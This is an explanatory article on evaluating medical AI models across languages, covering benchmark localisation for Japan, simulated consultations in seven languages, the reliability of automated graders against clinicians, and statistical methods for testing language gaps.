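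In the next step, both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria. They objected most often to the plain translations that specialists had kept (14.1%), compared with 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 5.0% of the model's drafts. The specialists may have accepted so many of the drafts partly because of anchoring, since they saw the model's text when they decided.

Hisada and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 mostly added detail, so its substantive drafts were typically 15% longer than the translations. Physicians changed point values, split criteria and removed duplicates. This difference is weak evidence about what models can do, because the instructions forbade GPT-5.5 to change points or to add, delete, merge or split criteria.

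### Changes that only look local

After the specialists had finished, the reviewers found five criteria that still relied on foreign assumptions. All five looked finished because they contained a Japanese term. Each named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the relevant service, kept the foreign organisation beside the Japanese one, or followed a foreign convention for grouping drugs.

A search for leftover American names would miss most such errors. The team's briefing for physicians included an Italian conversation about a cough syrup, where replacing only the brand name with a Japanese one would have been worse than leaving it alone. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so the criterion also had to change, or it would have penalised a correct statement about them.

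None of the five steps involved patients. Questionnaire translators would ask some patients to read the text, and that might be worth doing here too. Physicians can verify that a support line exists, but they would have trouble judging whether a frightened patient would understand the advice to call it.

### Eighteen models on two versions

Hisada and colleagues ran 18 models on both versions, collecting three answers per conversation and scoring them with an automated grader they had checked against physicians' judgements. The average score rose from 0.424 on the machine-translated version to 0.451 on the localized one, a difference of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.049).

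The ranking of the models changed little. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings by comparing every possible pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen models form 153 pairs. Of these, 139 kept their order and 14 swapped, so τ = (139 − 14) / 153 = 0.817. A τ of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

Fourteen swaps can still matter to someone choosing a model. On the machine-translated version, Weblab-MedLLM, an open model with extra training on Japanese medical texts, scored 0.517 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.497. On the localized version, Weblab-MedLLM scored 0.510 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.574. Claude Opus 5.5 led Weblab-MedLLM by 0.018 on the translated version and by 0.103 on the localized one. A hospital that saw only the translated scores might consider Claude Opus 5.5 and Weblab-MedLLM equal and pick the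 cheaper one.

The team studied the effect of the rubric alone in the 44 cases whose conversations were the same in both versions, where the grader could judge identical answers against both sets of criteria. The grader doesn't always give the same verdict twice, so the criteria whose wording stayed the same show how often a verdict changes by chance.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that flipped, % |
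|---|---|
| None | 7.3 |
| New translation with the same content | 10.7 |
| Content adapted to Japan | 25.5 |
| Text changed during the later physician review | 28.3 |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7 |

If the modified criteria have the same background rate of chance flips, the new text changes about one verdict in ten. Flip rates also rise with the amount of medical content that changed, as expected if localization is the cause. A flip alone doesn't show which verdict was right. The reason to trust the localized verdict is that physicians reviewed the criteria.

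Many flips involved penalties. Models incurred penalties 7.1 percentage points less often on negative criteria that the team had adapted to Japan than on the translated originals. Some of the earlier penalties were for breaking rules that don't apply in Japan.

### One answer, two scores

The clearest example is a case of sudden chest pain from a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. In Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive, and mentioned #7119, a phone line that advises people on whether they need emergency care. The answer scored 0.51 on the machine-translated version and 0.84 on the localized one.

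The grader gave the same verdict on 21 of the rubric's 25 criteria, so the whole difference in score came from the other four. One awarded nine points for telling the user to call an ambulance, but its translation still required the Brazilian numbers 191, 192 or 193. The answer also lost points under the translated rubric for not telling the user to take aspirin.

None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met the translated emergency-call criterion, but 48 met the localized version. The other six recommended an ambulance or a trip to the emergency department without giving the number. Taken alone, the translated result would wrongly suggest that none of these models can tell a Japanese patient how to call an ambulance.

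Hisada and colleagues chose this case because a single kind of change explained several flips, so its difference of 0.33 is far from typical. Across the 44 cases with identical conversations, the average score rose by only 0.018, and the confidence interval includes zero.

### Why the averages stay stable

Many verdicts can be wrong even when the average change is this small, partly because a faulty criterion often affects every model equally. All 18 models lost the same nine points over the Brazilian phone numbers, which lowered their scores but did not change their ranking.

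Errors in a translated rubric can cancel out in the total score. Suppose an answer fails to earn eight points because it gives the Japanese emergency number, but earns eight for recommending a medicine that Japanese pharmacies don't sell. The total is the same as under a correct rubric, even though both scoring decisions are wrong.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) found the same stability in model rankings after a change unrelated to countries. In HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark based on clinicians' chats, some criteria give full points for "at least one of" several actions, and others give points only for all of them. Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds into separate criteria and regraded the same answers. In one configuration, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by an average of 15.9 points in the affected conversations. But the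 ranking of six models under a common grader stayed exactly the same, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that a rubric is sound.

A translated rubric that has not been adapted to local practice may be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is unsuitable for finding out which advice a model gets wrong in Japan. It is also unsuitable for training, because it would reward a model for giving Japanese patients Brazilian phone numbers.

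### What localization costs

The main drawback is that adapted cases are no longer parallel to the originals. Hisada and colleagues changed 35 of the 79 conversations, so the models were answering different questions in those cases. The average score rose by 0.040 in the changed cases, which accounted for most of the overall rise. The new questions may have been easier for the models or a better match for the new criteria.

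The team also repaired faults in HealthBench. About a third of the 67 problems that reviewers flagged came from the English source. One criterion deducted eight points for telling a user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line, which is good advice, so the team changed it to award eight points. Another rubric could both award seven points and deduct ten for the same suggestion about skipping doses of an antidepressant. A third criterion was incomplete and read only "Uses heavily technical terms like."

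These repairs would have improved the benchmark in any language. To separate them from the changes for Japan, the team had two language models classify each change twice and counted only unanimous results:

| Reason for the change | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to Japan | 335 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| General improvement, including repairs | 58 |
| No unanimous classification | 148 |
| Text unchanged | 240 |

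The other ten criteria were new. Because 148 changes were unclassified, repairs to the rubric are not fully separated from localization, and a higher score on the localized version than on English HealthBench could reflect the repairs as easily as good Japanese. A cleaner design would repair the English rubric first, then translate it, then localize the translation. Neither the difference between the English and translated versions nor the difference between the translated and localized versions would then include the repairs.

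Comparing scores between two localized versions is even harder. If a model scored 0.61 on a Japanese version and 0.52 on a Kenyan one, the gap might come from the language, the diseases or the strictness of the physicians who revised each rubric. Teams could keep a common core of unchanged cases and report scores on it separately, much as questionnaire translators harmonize their versions. But those scores would not cover the differences in local medicine that made adaptation necessary.

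Adaptation is also expensive. Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case and paid about 860,000 yen for 80 cases. At that rate, all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take 5,000 hours and about 54 million yen for Japan alone. Parts of the adapted set would soon need revision, since the Japanese hypertension guidelines changed in 2025 and the rules for catch-up vaccination against human papillomavirus changed in the 2026 financial year.

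### Starting from local sources

Some researchers avoid adaptation by writing new items from a country's own documents. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench-BR in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*. Despite its name, it is not a version of HealthBench. It contains 1,780 statements, half true and half false, based on 178 official Brazilian guidelines. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements in pairs, with the false one differing from the true one in a single detail, such as a dose or the interval between check-ups.

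Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3% on the half of the guidelines reserved for testing, the best result among the general-purpose models. Guessing would score 50%, and correcting for this lowers the model's score to about 59%. A much smaller open model scored 59.4% uncorrected, but reached 90.0% when a search program supplied it with relevant guideline passages. Much of the apparent weakness in Brazilian medicine was therefore due to a lack of access to the right document.

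HealthBench-BR closely matches Brazilian medical practice, but it has no English counterpart, so it can't be used to measure how model performance differs between languages. A Hausa test is also based on local practice, as set out in Nigerian guidelines. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises criticisms of HealthBench by Kenyan researchers, who fault it for neglecting tropical diseases. They have proposed an alternative with a similar local basis but have not yet run an evaluation.

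Like *WorldMedQA-V*, ClinicalBr, described in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), reverses the usual direction of translation, which allows some comparison between languages. It consists of 2,892 cases from Brazilian medical journals, each in Portuguese and English. Where the original report was in Portuguese, errors in the English translation could again make the gap in performance between the languages look smaller than it is.

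## Running and grading consultations in other languages

Once a case is ready, researchers choose the language of the instructions to the model, the format of the answer and the grader. Each choice can change the score even when the patient's story stays the same.

### Four languages in one test

Suppose a researcher tests a model on the Swahili version of the vignette about the woman with the tight chest. The instructions could be in English or Swahili. The model might reason in English and answer in Swahili, or answer in English although the patient wrote in Swahili. A "Swahili score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the language of the instructions, case, reasoning and answer.

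English and Swahili instructions reflect different ways of using a model. A health app's developer writes its hidden instructions once, probably in English, and patients then type in Swahili. Someone who opens a general chatbot types everything in Swahili.

The language a model reasons in is visible only if the model writes out its reasoning. *HealMed* examined 15 answers in each of three languages from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, an open medical model. All 15 Chinese answers came with written reasoning, all in Chinese. Nine of the 15 Japanese answers had written reasoning, seven of them mainly in Japanese. Seven of the 15 Thai answers had written reasoning, all mainly in English, even when the answer was in Thai.

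A model that reasons in English is not necessarily weak in Thai. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored at least as high in Thai as in Japanese on all four multiple-choice datasets, though those questions left little room for written reasoning.

Answering in the wrong language is a more serious problem. HealMed's automated grader, GPT-5.5, flagged wrong or mixed language in 17.0% of Swahili answers and 30.9% of Zulu answers. It recorded these flags separately from its ratings of medical quality, so an English answer to a Zulu question could earn a high score even though a patient who reads only Zulu could not use it.

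### English or matching instructions

Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested how much the language of the instructions matters in epilepsy in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*. They gave models 1,269 short descriptions of seizures, such as "right upper limb ballistic-like movement", and asked how likely each seizure was to have started in each of seven brain regions. The correct answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed the region.

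For the language experiment, the researchers used DeepL to translate the descriptions into French, Spanish and Chinese. They tested GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Both have long been superseded. The models received the translated symptoms with instructions in either English or the language of the symptoms.

Both models scored highest when everything was in English. When the symptoms were translated but the instructions stayed in English, GPT-4's score fell by 1.91% and Mixtral's by 2.41%, and neither fall was statistically significant. When the instructions were in the same language as the translated symptoms, GPT-4's score fell by 1.4%, again not significantly, but Mixtral's fell by 8%.

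That 8% drop is larger than it looks, because a program that always picked the most common region would score 38%, and Mixtral scored about 52% in English without examples. Mixtral lost between a third and almost two-thirds of its advantage over that program, depending on whether the 8% is relative or in percentage points.

Mixtral's trouble apparently came from the translated instructions, not the translated symptoms. The answer format may have been partly responsible. When the instructions were in French, Spanish or Chinese, so were the names of the brain regions, and a program had to find each name and its percentage in the reply. The program recorded 0% for any region without a readable number, so it could have counted a correct answer as wrong if Mixtral named the region in an unexpected way. A count of unreadable replies in each language would show how often this happened.

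Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, using practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing examination. Professional medical translators prepared the 114 questions in German, French and Italian. Five models answered each question ten times with English instructions and ten times with instructions in the question's language.

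Overall, English instructions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.81 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.05). At 70% accuracy, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 4.22, or 81% accuracy.

The best models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, averaged 87% and 84% and gained little or nothing from English instructions. The two Llama models did worst, especially with French and Italian instructions.

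Here too, the format may explain part of the difference. The researchers told the models to return only the letter of the answer and cut off each reply after ten tokens, only a few words. A model that began with the French for "The correct answer to the question is" could have reached the limit before giving the letter. The English instructions may have helped the weaker models follow the format, whether or not they also helped with the medicine.

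Strasser and colleagues also asked the two best models to explain their wrong answers to German questions. GPT-4o made 11 errors under both German and English instructions, and one more under English only. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made eight errors under both and five more under English only. These numbers are small, but English instructions did not appear to help the stronger models.

Researchers who include small open models in a comparison should therefore run both versions of the instructions. If they use only matching instructions, they might mistake a formatting problem for a lack of medical knowledge, but with English instructions alone they would miss a problem that patients typing in their own language would encounter.

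### A simulated consultation, step by step

In a consultation, the model has to ask for the relevant information, so the language can affect every exchange. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned US licensing examination questions into simulated consultations. GPT-4 sorted the information in each question into a case file, and the researchers checked the files. GPT-4 then translated them into Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Persian and Spanish, and native speakers corrected the translations. This produced 107 cases in each of seven languages, including English.

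The model under test plays the doctor. GPT-4 plays the patient, the reader of test results and the moderator who marks the diagnosis. One of the paper's sample cases is a 45-year-old man with a blood clot in his lung. In Korean, a case like his would go through these steps:

1. The doctor model receives a one-line task, which is to evaluate a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. Its instructions tell it to speak Korean and to give its commands in Korean.
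2. It questions the patient. GPT-4 answers from the case file in one to three sentences, for example that the pain started while he was walking his dog.
3. It orders tests with a fixed command, "Request Test" followed by the name of the test. GPT-4 finds the result in the file. The man's electrocardiogram is normal, but a scan of his lung arteries shows the clot.
4. After at most 20 questions and test requests, it writes "Diagnosis Ready" and names the disease.
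5. The moderator compares this diagnosis with the correct one, pulmonary embolism, and answers yes or no.

In the third step, GPT-4 may reply "Normal Readings" if a requested test is not in the file, and this weakness matters more in translation. If the doctor model's request uses a Korean name for the lung scan that GPT-4 does not match to the one in the file, GPT-4 may report the scan as normal. The doctor model may then rule out the correct diagnosis, which would be a reasonable inference from the reported result.

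### AgentClinic's scores in seven languages

The scores in this table are the percentage of cases that each model diagnosed correctly. All the models are now obsolete, so the scores are useful mainly as an example of how hard such results are to interpret.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.2 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.4 | 10.3 |
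| Hindi | 51.1 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| French | 50.5 | 24.5 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 48.7 | 19.6 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Korean | 47.4 | 20.6 | 3.7 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Persian | 45.3 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | 42.9 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Every model did best in English. GPT-4 diagnosed 43 of the 107 cases in English and 12 in Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied much less, by about 10 points between its best and worst languages.

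Several scores are implausible as measures of medical ability. GPT-4o scored 3.7% in Korean, while GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model, scored 35.4%, almost as high as its own score in English. Llama 3 solved no cases in Spanish. GPT-4o did far worse in French than in Hindi, although French has more training text and is closer to English. On the Swiss examination questions, though, GPT-4o was consistently accurate in French, German and Italian.

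Even the English scores are open to question. GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored 40.2%, compared with 51.6% in the paper's main English test of 215 cases.

### Finding the part that failed

A low score in Korean can come from the doctor model or from another part of the evaluation. The table lists ways each part could fail outside English, with a test for each failure.

| Part | Possible failure | Test |
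|---|---|---|
| Translated case file | An error that changes the diagnosis | Ask a bilingual clinician to diagnose the case from the translated file |
| Doctor model's commands | A request or diagnosis in a form that the program does not recognise | Count the consultations that end without a recognised diagnosis |
| Patient | A symptom left out or changed | Compare the patient's replies with the case file |
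| Test results | "Normal Readings" for a test whose result is abnormal | Check every normal result against the case file |
| Moderator | A correct diagnosis rejected because it uses a synonym | Have bilingual clinicians mark a sample again |

Every doctor model worked with GPT-4 as the patient, test reader and moderator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed about 51 of the 107 Korean cases with this setup, so those three roles worked well enough in at least that many. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed four, so it failed in more than 40 cases where Claude succeeded with the same translated file.

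The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o wrote its commands or diagnoses in a form that the program or the moderator did not accept. The same could be true of Llama 3 in Spanish, since a score of exactly zero is more typical of a formatting failure than of poor diagnostic skill. GPT-4o might still lack diagnostic skill in Korean. To tell which, researchers could give it the complete Korean case file and ask only for the diagnosis. If it did well, the problem would be in the consultation.

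The smaller difference between Claude's scores in English and Chinese is harder to explain. Claude may have been weaker in Chinese, but GPT-4 may also have been a less helpful patient or a less reliable moderator in Chinese.

In English-language experiments, the choice of model to play the patient affected the doctor model's accuracy. Schmidgall and colleagues found that a GPT-4 doctor scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. They noticed that the GPT-4 patient volunteered more information, while the GPT-3.5 patient tended to repeat the doctor's question. If a GPT-4 patient volunteered less in Persian than in English, the Persian cases would be harder for every doctor model.

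Cutting the limit from 20 turns to 10 lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%, partly because it often gave no diagnosis. A model that needs extra turns in Hindi to repeat a misunderstood question or test request would lose points in the same way.

Three doctors rated the realism of 20 of the English dialogues from 1 to 10. The test reader averaged 6.3, and one complaint was that it left out some requested values. If GPT-4 made such mistakes in English, it probably made at least as many in the other languages.

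### What the native speakers did not see

Schmidgall and colleagues describe the native speakers' work in a single sentence. They do not report how many people took part, whether any had medical training, whether they saw the English text, or how much they changed. They also give no scores for the uncorrected translations, so the effect of the corrections is unknown.

A more basic limitation is that native speakers corrected only the case files. The doctor model reads the patient's replies, which GPT-4 writes afresh in every consultation. Even if a Persian file is flawless, the simulated patient could describe "pins and needles" as sharp objects in her foot. The doctors who rated realism read only English dialogues. Researchers who use simulated patients therefore need native speakers to read a sample of the finished dialogues as well as the files.

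### HealMed's grader and the clinicians

AgentClinic's moderator only checks whether two diagnoses match. Grading a full answer to a patient's question requires more judgement, and the grader may be stricter in one language than in another.

In *HealMed*, GPT-5.5 received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer in the target language, and grading instructions in English. It rated the model's answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. The answer's score was the average of these five ratings.

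To check these scores, the team had medical experts rate some of the same answers in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, the experts rated three models' answers to 15 questions, or 45 answers in total.

| Language | Experts' average | Grader's average | Scores within one point, % | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
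| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4 | 0.11 |

GPT-5.5's scores agreed well with the Thai experts' scores and poorly with the Japanese experts'. Its average score was nearly the same in all three languages, but the experts' averages differed. The Japanese answers may have been better than the Thai ones in ways GPT-5.5's scores did not reflect, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Different experts rated each language, so telling these explanations apart would require a calibration set that all of them had rated.

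The team published one typical example from each language. The expert and GPT-5.5 gave identical ratings in the Thai example but different ones in the Japanese example. The Japanese question was about the advantages and disadvantages of different gene sequencing technologies, and the model gave a short, general answer. The expert took off two points for completeness and gave full marks for everything else. GPT-5.5 took off three points for completeness and one each for agreement with the reference, consensus and appropriateness, because the answer did not compare specific technologies.

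GPT-5.5 was instructed to distinguish missing information from incorrect or misleading information, but it penalised the same omission under four headings. GPT-5.5 and the experts differed most on agreement with the reference, where GPT-5.5 scored the Japanese answers 1.04 points lower on average than the experts did.

### How a narrow range lowers concordance

The concordance coefficient measures how close two sets of scores come to being identical. The usual formula is

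concordance = 2*r**s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. The result is 1 only if the two scores in every pair are equal.

A difference in strictness between graders lowers the concordance coefficient more when the scores vary little. Suppose a grader scores every answer exactly 0.76 points lower than the expert does. The concordance is 0.74 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, but 0.24 if the standard deviation is 0.3.

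The Japanese experts' average of 4.68 is close to the maximum of 5, so their scores probably varied little. The concordance of 0.11 therefore does not prove that GPT-5.5 could barely tell good Japanese answers from bad ones. But the gap between its scores and the experts' did vary. If GPT-5.5 had scored every answer exactly 0.76 points lower than the experts did, all its scores would have been within one point of theirs, and more than a third were not.

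### When strictness looks like a language gap

A strict grader does not distort a comparison between languages if it is equally strict in all of them. Let *b* be the grader's average score minus the experts' average for the same answers. The measured language gap is then

measured gap = true gap + (*b*ₑ − *b*ₗ)

where the subscripts stand for English and the other language. For Japanese, *b* was −0.76. If it were also −0.76 in English, the two would cancel. If it were −0.50 in English, the grader would add 0.26 points to the gap.

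This matters because HealMed's average gap between English and each of the other higher-resource languages was only 0.09 to 0.27 points, small enough for a modest difference in strictness to create or conceal. The team did not report a check against experts in English, so the English value is unknown. It also reported none in Swahili or Zulu, where the gaps were much larger and GPT-5.5 found the most language problems.

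### Yes-or-no verdicts in JHealthBench-L

Hisada and colleagues got a better result in Japanese with a different kind of grading. Their grader only has to decide whether an answer meets a particular criterion, such as telling the user to call 119. Two physicians per case judged a total of 77 answers against the same criteria, and the research team settled their disagreements. The team then used the 997 final verdicts to test nine graders, some of which were the same model with different settings.

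The researchers measured agreement with balanced F1. For one type of verdict, F1 is

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *f* + *m*)

where *c* is the number of verdicts of that type that the grader got right, *f* is the number it gave wrongly and *m* is the number it missed. Balanced F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict. In this set, 48% of the verdicts were "met", and a balanced F1 of 0.85 means that the grader was right about 85% of the time.

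The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. Its balanced F1 was 0.851 (95% confidence interval 0.826 to 0.874). With reasoning on, it scored 0.820 or 0.825, depending on the setting. Agreement between the two physicians was lower, at 0.756.

The grader's figure compares it with the agreed verdicts, while the physicians' figure compares two individuals, so the figures don't show that the grader is more reliable than a physician. When Hisada and colleagues compared each physician with the agreed verdicts, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly better than the grader. This comparison favours the physicians, because the agreed verdicts were based on their own. A fair test would need a physician who had no part in the agreed verdicts.

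All nine graders were stricter than the physicians, but by very different amounts. On average, Qwen3.8-27B scored a case 0.046 below the physicians' agreed score, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored it 0.219 below. Switching from the first grader to the second would lower the average score by about 0.17, more than six times the effect of localizing the benchmark for Japan.

English graders scored lower in a related test, between 0.667 and 0.674 on 52 cases that overlap with a public set of English verdicts from HealthBench. That test compared the graders with individual physicians, whose agreement with each other was only 0.728, while the Japanese test used verdicts that physicians had discussed. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that models grade better in Japanese.

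### Why the two Japanese results differ

The concordance of 0.11 in *HealMed* and the F1 of 0.851 in JHealthBench-L both describe automated grading in Japanese, but they are different statistics from different tasks. Even careful physicians are more likely to disagree about whether an incomplete answer deserves a 3 or a 4 than about whether it mentions 119, Japan's ambulance number.

Hisada and colleagues also had several advantages over the HealMed team. They chose the best of nine graders, translated the grading instructions into Japanese, and compared the grader's verdicts with ones that had been confirmed on a second review. The HealMed team tested one grader, with English instructions, against the experts' own ratings.

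JHealthBench-L's larger sample is less of an advantage over HealMed's than it seems. Its 997 verdicts cover only 77 answers, and a grader that misreads one answer may misjudge it on several criteria. HealMed tested 45 answers in Japanese, so the two studies are not far apart in their number of independent answers.

The two results are closer when scores for whole answers are compared. Qwen3.8-27B's score for a case differed from the physicians' agreed score by 0.144 on average, which would be about 0.6 points on HealMed's scale from 1 to 5, since most HealthBench scores lie between 0 and 1. HealMed's grader differed from the Japanese experts by at least 0.76 points on average. The two physicians in JHealthBench-L differed from each other by 0.235, or about 0.9 points on HealMed's scale.

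By this rough conversion, HealMed's grader was somewhat worse than JHealthBench-L's, but its scores may have differed from the experts' no more than one physician's differ from another's. Researchers who need to know which advice a model gets wrong should still prefer yes-or-no criteria, because a clinician can check each verdict separately.

Neither method catches everything. A rubric-based grader can miss a dangerous statement if no criterion covers it. Hisada and colleagues tested their grader only on the localized version, so its accuracy on most of the machine-translated criteria is untested.

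### Changing graders between languages

Clinicians who can grade long answers in Swahili or Yoruba are hard to find, so a team may be tempted to use whatever graders are available for each language. Yang and colleagues tested models on 30 HealthBench conversations in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba, and report that performance differed between languages, as it had on multiple-choice questions. The reliability of such a result depends on whether the same grader marked all six languages.

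If a language model grades the English answers and clinicians grade the rest, the change of grader can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. Suppose a model's answers deserve 0.60 in both English and Japanese. If GPT-6.1-Sol grades as strictly in English as it did in Japanese, it will give the English answers about 0.38, while the clinicians give the Japanese answers 0.60, and the tested model will seem much better in Japanese. If the Japanese answers deserved only 0.38, the two languages would get about the same score, hiding a large gap.

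The error comes from the graders, so it would be the same with 3,000 conversations as with 30. Researchers can correct for it afterwards only if both graders have marked some of the same answers.

The simplest solution is to use one automated grader for every language and have clinicians grade a sample in each, including English. Comparing the two sets of grades gives an estimate of how strict the grader is in each language, although the clinicians may also differ in strictness.

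Researchers can also test the grader by giving it the same answers in two languages. Professionals would translate a set of English answers into Swahili, and bilingual clinicians would confirm that the medical content is unchanged. The grader would then mark both versions against the same criteria. If it scored the Swahili answers 0.10 lower on average, the tested model's medical knowledge could not explain the difference, because both versions contain the same advice. The difference could still reflect stricter grading in Swahili, awkward translation, or both, so the clinicians should also check that the Swahili reads naturally.

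## Separating a language effect from chance

A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly in English may answer only 150 correctly in Swahili even if it is equally good in both languages. It might have made some lucky guesses in English, or the sample might include several questions that are unusually hard for it in Swahili. Statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. They don't identify the cause of a gap, so a bad translation or a stricter grader can produce a highly significant result.

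### Comparing answers in pairs

Some questions are hard in every language. Comparing only the total English and Swahili scores ignores that both versions contain the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions add noise to the comparison. Comparing the two answers to each question removes much of that noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for two models that answer the same questions, and the reasoning also applies to one model tested in two languages.

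Let *b* be the number of questions the model gets right only in English, and *c* the number it gets right only in the other language. On *n* questions, the language gap is

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Questions that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, do not affect the gap. If language makes no difference, each of the other *b* + *c* questions is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

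statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and researchers usually call such a value significant. The table shows two invented models, each with a gap of five points on 200 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 142 | 130 |
| Right only in English (*b*) | 18 | 30 |
| Right only in Swahili (*c*) | 8 | 20 |
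| Wrong in both languages | 32 | 20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 3.85 | 2.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap, points | 0.1 to 9.9 | −1.9 to 11.9 |

Both models score 80% in English and 75% in Swahili, but only Model A's gap is significant. Model B answered 30 questions correctly only in English and 20 only in Swahili, a split that would not be unusual in 50 coin tosses. A confidence interval for the gap calculated from the totals alone would run from −3.2 to 13.2 points for both models, so it would not show that Model A's gap is significant.

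Model A's result is borderline. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the statistic in the form above, but *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, to correct for small counts. The correction lowers Model A's statistic to 3.1. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives a *p*-value of 0.08, so the gap cannot be considered established.

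### AgentClinic's English and Chinese scores

AgentClinic, the benchmark of simulated consultations, has 107 cases in each language. Schmidgall and colleagues gave confidence intervals for other parts of the benchmark but not for the comparison between languages. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when counts are small.

| Model | English: correct cases | 95% interval, % | Chinese: correct cases | 95% interval, % |
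|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43 | 31 to 50 | 12 | 7 to 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 44 to 62 | 46 | 34 to 52 |

GPT-4's gap of 31 cases between languages is too large to be chance. McNemar's statistic would be smallest if GPT-4 never solved the same case in both languages, which would leave 55 cases solved in only one. Even then, the statistic would be 31² / 55 = 17.5.

Claude's intervals overlap, but the difference between languages could still be significant, because separate intervals don't account for the pairing. Its gap of 11 cases is significant only if its results differed between the languages on 31 cases or fewer (11² / 31 = 3.9). Readers can't work out that number from the overall scores, so benchmark developers should publish *b* and *c* for each language.

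### Repeated runs

A single run can't show whether a model knew an answer or guessed it. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Researchers can run each question several times in each language and compare the shares of correct answers. If a model is right in five of five runs in English and two of five in Swahili, the difference for that question is 0.6. The language gap is the average of these differences across all questions.

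Repetition reduces only part of the noise. Miller gives the variance of a score as

variance = (*V* + *E* / *K*) / *n*

where *V* is the variation in difficulty between questions, *E* is the average variation between runs on the same question, *K* is the number of runs and *n* is the number of questions. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

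Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty. On the 164 programming problems in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing alone gives a standard error of about 4 points for the difference between two models, and averaging repeated runs as well reduces it to 1 to 2 points.

Running 200 questions five times still tests only 200 questions, and translating them does not add independent questions. Miller showed this for translations with MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for the overall score, but grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. Similarly, an average over the nine languages in *HealMed* is based on 1,000 questions, not 9,000.

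Some teams instead set the temperature to 0, so the model chooses the most likely word each time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model that would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would always get it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. The score would therefore depend more on which questions were in the sample.

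### Testing many languages

A researcher who tests 20 languages at the 5% level should expect about one significant gap even if none is real. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every *p*-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is less strict, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

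Suppose three languages have *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The Bonferroni correction changes them to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, so only the first remains significant. The Holm correction gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three remain significant.

Researchers who run hundreds of tests often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of trying to prevent every false finding. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it to 408 comparisons across models, languages and categories.

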